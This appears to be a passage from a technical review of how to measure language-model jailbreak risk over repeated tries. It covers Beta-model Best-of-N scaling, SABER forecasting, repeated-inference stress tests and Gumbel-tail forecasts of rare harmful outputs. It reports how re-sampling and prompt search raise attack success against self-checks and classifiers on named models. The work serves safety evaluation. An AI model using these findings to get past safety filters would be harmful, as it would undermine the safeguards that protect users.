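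Published tests usually either vary the prompt or repeat it, but not both. Golsefid varied the text of mathematics problems in graded steps, and the stress test by Broadwater described below re-runs identical prompts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately for attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 100 tries on each of 100 harmful behaviours. When a separate classifier screened the requests, varying the wording raised the number of behaviours that got through from 13 to 57. When the model itself had to judge each request before answering, varying the wording had no clear effect, but one way of rewriting the request raised the number from 7 to 67, even though the prompt stayed the same across tries.

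The self-check is weak against re-running because the model randomly samples a new safety verdict on each try. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step. Their result for the classifier shows that this does not remove the other source of variation.

Repeated sampling also requires runs that differ. The same researchers first ran their model with a fixed prompt, a fixed seed and a temperature of 0, at which it should always choose the most likely next token, so their 100 tries were in effect one try. They now divide the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of runs, and this ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 after they raised the temperature. A low ratio doesn't always mean the sampling failed, because a filter that blocks a request may return the same refusal every time.

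A language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked two commercial models 20 harmless questions, ten times each, at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Why the mean does not give the risk over N tries

When the mean failure probability is 1%, the share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 tries depends on how failures are spread across prompts. If every prompt fails on 1% of tries, the share is about 63%. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the share is 1%, however many tries there are.

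These are the two extremes. Let μ be the mean failure probability over prompts and R_N the at-least-one-failure rate for N tries, which is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the prompts. As a function of p, that expression bends downwards and runs from 0 to 1, so it lies on or above the straight line between those points. Averaging over prompts gives

$$\mu\;\le\;R_N\;\le\;1-(1-\mu)^N .$$

The upper limit applies when all prompts are equally risky and the lower one when each prompt always fails or never does.

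Two defences of Gemma-2-9B that Zhang and colleagues tested come close to these extremes. The self-check stopped 99.8% of single tries and the classifier stopped 95.6%, so the self-check's mean failure rate was about 20 times lower. Over 100 tries per behaviour, however, the self-check's roughly 20 failures were spread over 12 of the 100 behaviours, while the classifier's roughly 440 were concentrated in 10. The upper limit on the number of behaviours let through was about 18 for the self-check and 99 for the classifier.

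If the tester has M graded answers to a prompt, k of them failures, the chance that a random choice of N answers contains at least one failure is exactly

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

With 2 failures in 100 answers and N = 10, the estimate is 19.1%. The formula works only up to N = M. For larger N, the tester has to assume something about the prompts that have not failed yet.

### The Beta model

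The usual assumption is that the failure probabilities of different prompts follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. The share of prompts that survive N tries is then the average of (1 − p)^N over that distribution:

$$1-R_N=\int_0^1(1-p)^N\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{\mathrm B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp=\frac{\mathrm B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{\mathrm B(\alpha,\beta)}=\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

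Here B(a, b) is the Beta function, the integral of p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) over p from 0 to 1. The factor for j in the product is the chance that the next try is harmless, given that the first j were. The chance of a failure on that try is therefore α/(α + β + j), which shrinks as j grows because the prompts that go longest without a failure tend to be the safest.

The logarithm of the product is close to minus the sum of α/(α + β + j), and that sum grows like α ln N. The surviving share therefore falls as a power of N:

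$$1-R_N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent α describes the prompts with failure probabilities near zero. A small α means that many prompts almost never fail, so R_N rises slowly.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived this law and fitted it to several attacks. For two of their attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted values give these rates:

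| | Random changes to letters | Text added by a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α and β | 0.37 and 2.14 | 0.16 and 0.44 |
| Rate for 1 try, from the formula | 14.7% | 26.7% |
| Rate for 100 tries, from the formula | 77% | 65% |
| Rate for 1,000 tries, from the formula | 90.3% | 75.5% |
| Rate for 1,000 tries, measured | 92.6% | 75.2% |

The second attack is nearly twice as successful on a single try, but in the measured data it falls behind at 15 tries. To halve the share of surviving requests, the first attack needs about 6.5 times as many tries and the second about 76 times as many. Feng and colleagues write in one place that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite. A separate study, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

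### SABER: forecasting 1,000 tries from 100

The forecasting method of Feng and colleagues, SABER, has three steps. The tester makes n tries on each request and counts the failures. The tester then chooses the α and β that make those counts most likely, using the binomial distribution for the tries and the Beta distribution for the requests. Finally, the observed rate at n tries anchors the forecast:

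$$\hat R_N=1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

The constant in the power law cancels, so a forecast from a measured share requires only α. If 20% of requests survive 100 tries and α is 0.4, the share that survives 1,000 is 20% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 8%.

The data came from 159 requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The researchers used three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic graders, for 12 combinations. They tried each request 10,000 times in each combination to establish the true rates, then forecast the rate at 1,000 tries from random subsets of 100 tries.

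The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that inserts each request's observed failure share into 1 − (1 − p)^N. The baseline does badly because it assigns zero risk to any request with no failures in 100 tries. In three of the 12 combinations, the true rate was above 99%, which leaves little room for error. Excluding them raises the averages to 2.1 and 15.6 points.

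Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. The largest error was an underestimate of 6 points. A developer who needs a cautious figure should therefore not use the point forecast as an upper limit.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- **The shape of the distribution.** The Beta model passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. In the others, the researchers report borderline results or too many requests that failed almost always or almost never.
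- **No unbreakable requests.** Under a Beta distribution, every request fails eventually. If a share π never fails, the rate levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, but 100 tries can hardly show whether it applies. A request with a failure probability of 0.0001 survives 100 tries 99% of the time and almost never survives 100,000.
- **Independent tries.** Each try redraws the attack's wording and the model's answer together, so the fitted α mixes the effects of rewording and re-running.
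- **The same population.** The values of α and β belong to one set of requests, one attack, one model and one grader.

For a fixed total number of tries, sampling more requests helps more than trying each request more times, as it does for the mean failure rate. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten tries on each of 1,000 requests. The real data had only 159 requests, and cutting them to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

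Grading errors, discussed earlier for single answers, do much more damage over many tries. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, independently each time, then 99.3% of requests that never produce a harmful answer will still appear to fail at least once in 1,000 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a real example in which unchanged requests were asked repeatedly. All of them appeared to succeed under a check that only looked for refusal phrases, compared with 50% under a language model with a stricter rubric and 42% under an informal manual review. The remaining successes are still notable because the requests had not been altered.

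The number of failures also depends on the threshold for harm. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with practically useful details, the number of behaviours that got past the self-check on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67 to 24. A tester should therefore have people check at least one flagged answer for every request counted as a failure.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Engineers expose electronic parts to heat and vibration to reveal faults quickly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this idea to language models by running prompts repeatedly and at higher sampling temperatures. The method allows small changes to the prompts, but the experiments reran identical ones.

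Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. A shallow test in the style of the benchmark used three answers per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test used 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another language model classified the answers.

In the shallow test, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989, where 1 is perfect. The deep test at temperature 0, with 9,000 answers per model, gave very different failure rates:

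| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Either of these, or an incoherent answer | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Under the broadest definition of failure, 100,000 such queries would produce about 19,500 failures from Gemma and 7,800 from GPT-OSS. The ratio between the two models' failure counts changes from 2.5 to 11 depending on the definition, because Gemma often failed to refuse clearly and GPT-OSS often produced gibberish.

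Sampling depth can't explain the contrast between the two tests, although Broadwater attributes it to depth, because the expected average is the same with three answers per prompt as with 100. The benchmark gives half a point to an answer that doesn't clearly refuse and nothing to a harmful or incoherent one. Scoring the deep test's results this way gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. These are at least four standard errors from the benchmark's scores of 0.978 and 0.989, so something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps the grading.

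Repeated runs lowered the share of prompts with no observed failure for all four models. This would happen with any model that fails only occasionally on some prompts, so the share reflects the number of runs as much as the model's safety.

The 9,000 answers also come from only 90 prompts. If each prompt always failed or never did, the standard error of Gemma's 19.5% failure rate would be 4.2 points, ten times the figure for independent answers. Broadwater computed intervals for the temperature comparison by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for the dependence between answers to the same prompt. Three of the models changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8. GPT-OSS failed less often at the higher temperature, about 3% of the time instead of 8%, so a higher temperature is not always a harsher test.

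### Counting only prompts that fail every time

Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite of the at-least-one-failure rate. They count a prompt as a successful jailbreak only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". If the k tries are independent and the prompt's failure probability is p, this happens with probability p^k. Under the Beta model, the average over prompts is

$$\mathbb E[p^k]=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+j}{\alpha+\beta+j},$$

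which falls roughly as k^(−β). The two criteria can give opposite impressions of one prompt. A prompt that fails half the time has a 99.9% chance of producing at least one failure in ten tries and only a 0.1% chance of failing on all ten. The strict criterion suits someone who asks whether an attack works reliably. It is a poor measure of safety where one harmful answer is enough.

The researchers tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of a safety classifier as graders. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

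With the grader's temperature at 1, the success rate of one attack under ten verdicts fell from 86% to 32%. With the temperature at 0, the drop disappeared, so the repeated verdicts had measured the grader's randomness and not the model's. To find out how consistently a prompt works, a tester has to generate a fresh answer for each try and grade it with a deterministic grader. Such a grader can still be consistently wrong.

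The precision of these figures is unclear because Monteuuis and colleagues mention a set of 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, with five random seeds for each prompt. For a rate of 80%, the standard error would be at least 5.7 percentage points with 10 prompts and could be as low as 0.6 with 1,000.

### Forecasting the worst query from the highest observed risks

SABER forecasts what happens when someone keeps trying a known set of requests. But once a developer releases a model, users will send it millions of queries that no test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) estimates how risky the worst of those queries will be.

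They start from each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the failure probability under re-running. They then look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one compute S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
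4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under broad conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the chance of exceeding a high score x is

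$$1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-c)/h}\big)\approx e^{-(x-c)/h},$$

with constants c and h. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in x.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by 0.75. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 10^−1.69, or 2%.

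The same line also gives the share of queries whose risk exceeds any chosen level, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

For the main test, a language model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. To save computation, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one fixed answer directly instead of sampling. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from 100 to 1,000 and compared the line with a *log-normal* method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores:

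| | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most forecasts are useful and a minority are badly wrong, but a developer cannot tell from the method which kind a given forecast is.

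In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities for Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 or 500 answers per query. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, against 0.47 for assuming that the highest observed risk would not grow. The forecasts reached only 10,000 queries, and they started from topics where some queries already had measurable risks, so there was less room for error.

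The fitted tail can fail in several ways:

- **The test set is too small.** The ten highest of 100 scores are the top 10%, which may not yet behave like a tail. Forecasting from 100 queries to 10,000 gave an average error of 2.15, slightly worse than the log-normal method's 2.10. With 1,000 queries the error fell to 1.29.
- **The ten points are noisy.** One unusual query can tilt the line. If the tester estimates p by sampling, queries with no observed failure have no usable score, and some of the highest estimates are high by luck.
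- **A rare kind of query is missing.** If one query in 100,000 triggers a special weakness, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of containing one. A line through the other scores carries no trace of it.
- **The risk has a ceiling.** A falling line implies that the worst probability approaches 100% as n grows. If no query can ever exceed 1%, the forecast will eventually be far too high.
- **The queries change.** Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution, while real attackers adapt to the model.

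They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would take six.

Later work has extended the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that the worst query exceeds a given risk, using 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. The researchers put a random 30% of these 7,725 texts in the test set and the rest in the simulated deployment. Nearly every request therefore had paraphrases in both, so the experiment covers new wordings of known requests but not new requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself to make forecasts from the Gumbel tail more accurate.

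### Sampling and prompt search at equal compute

For images, gradient attacks find failures that random noise almost never hits. Their advantage over random sampling is less clear for text. A gradient can suggest which tokens of a prompt to replace, but text is discrete, so the search has to test whole replacements. Running the same prompt repeatedly samples from the model's own distribution of answers, in which harmful answers may already have a measurable probability.

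Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between optimizing the attack prompt and sampling the model's responses. They measured computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps, and estimated that a backward pass takes twice as many as a forward pass over the same text.

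The five attacks all search for a better prompt, some with gradients and some without. In the usual version, the attacker runs the search for a fixed number of steps and then generates one answer at temperature 0. In the new version, the attacker generates many answers at temperature 0.7, either at the end or during the search. The experiments used 100 HarmBench requests and targeted four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two of which had special defences.

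In the best cases, adding samples raised the success rate by 37 percentage points at equal compute and cut the compute needed for an equal success rate by a factor of 100. Such gains are plausible because attacks usually use far more compute on the search than on sampling answers. In GCG, a well-known gradient-based search, the single final answer takes less than 0.01% of the compute, so 100 answers would add less than 1%. Beyer and colleagues also found that many common search strategies had little effect on how harmful the answers were, and that counting repeated samples could change the ranking of models by safety.

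The experiment shows that a robustness figure based on one answer to each optimised prompt can be much too favourable. It can't show whether random sampling alone or gradient search alone finds more failures for the same compute, because every attack in it includes some search. A tester who already runs a prompt search should sample many answers to the prompts it finds, at the temperature the product uses, and report the failure rate for several values of N.
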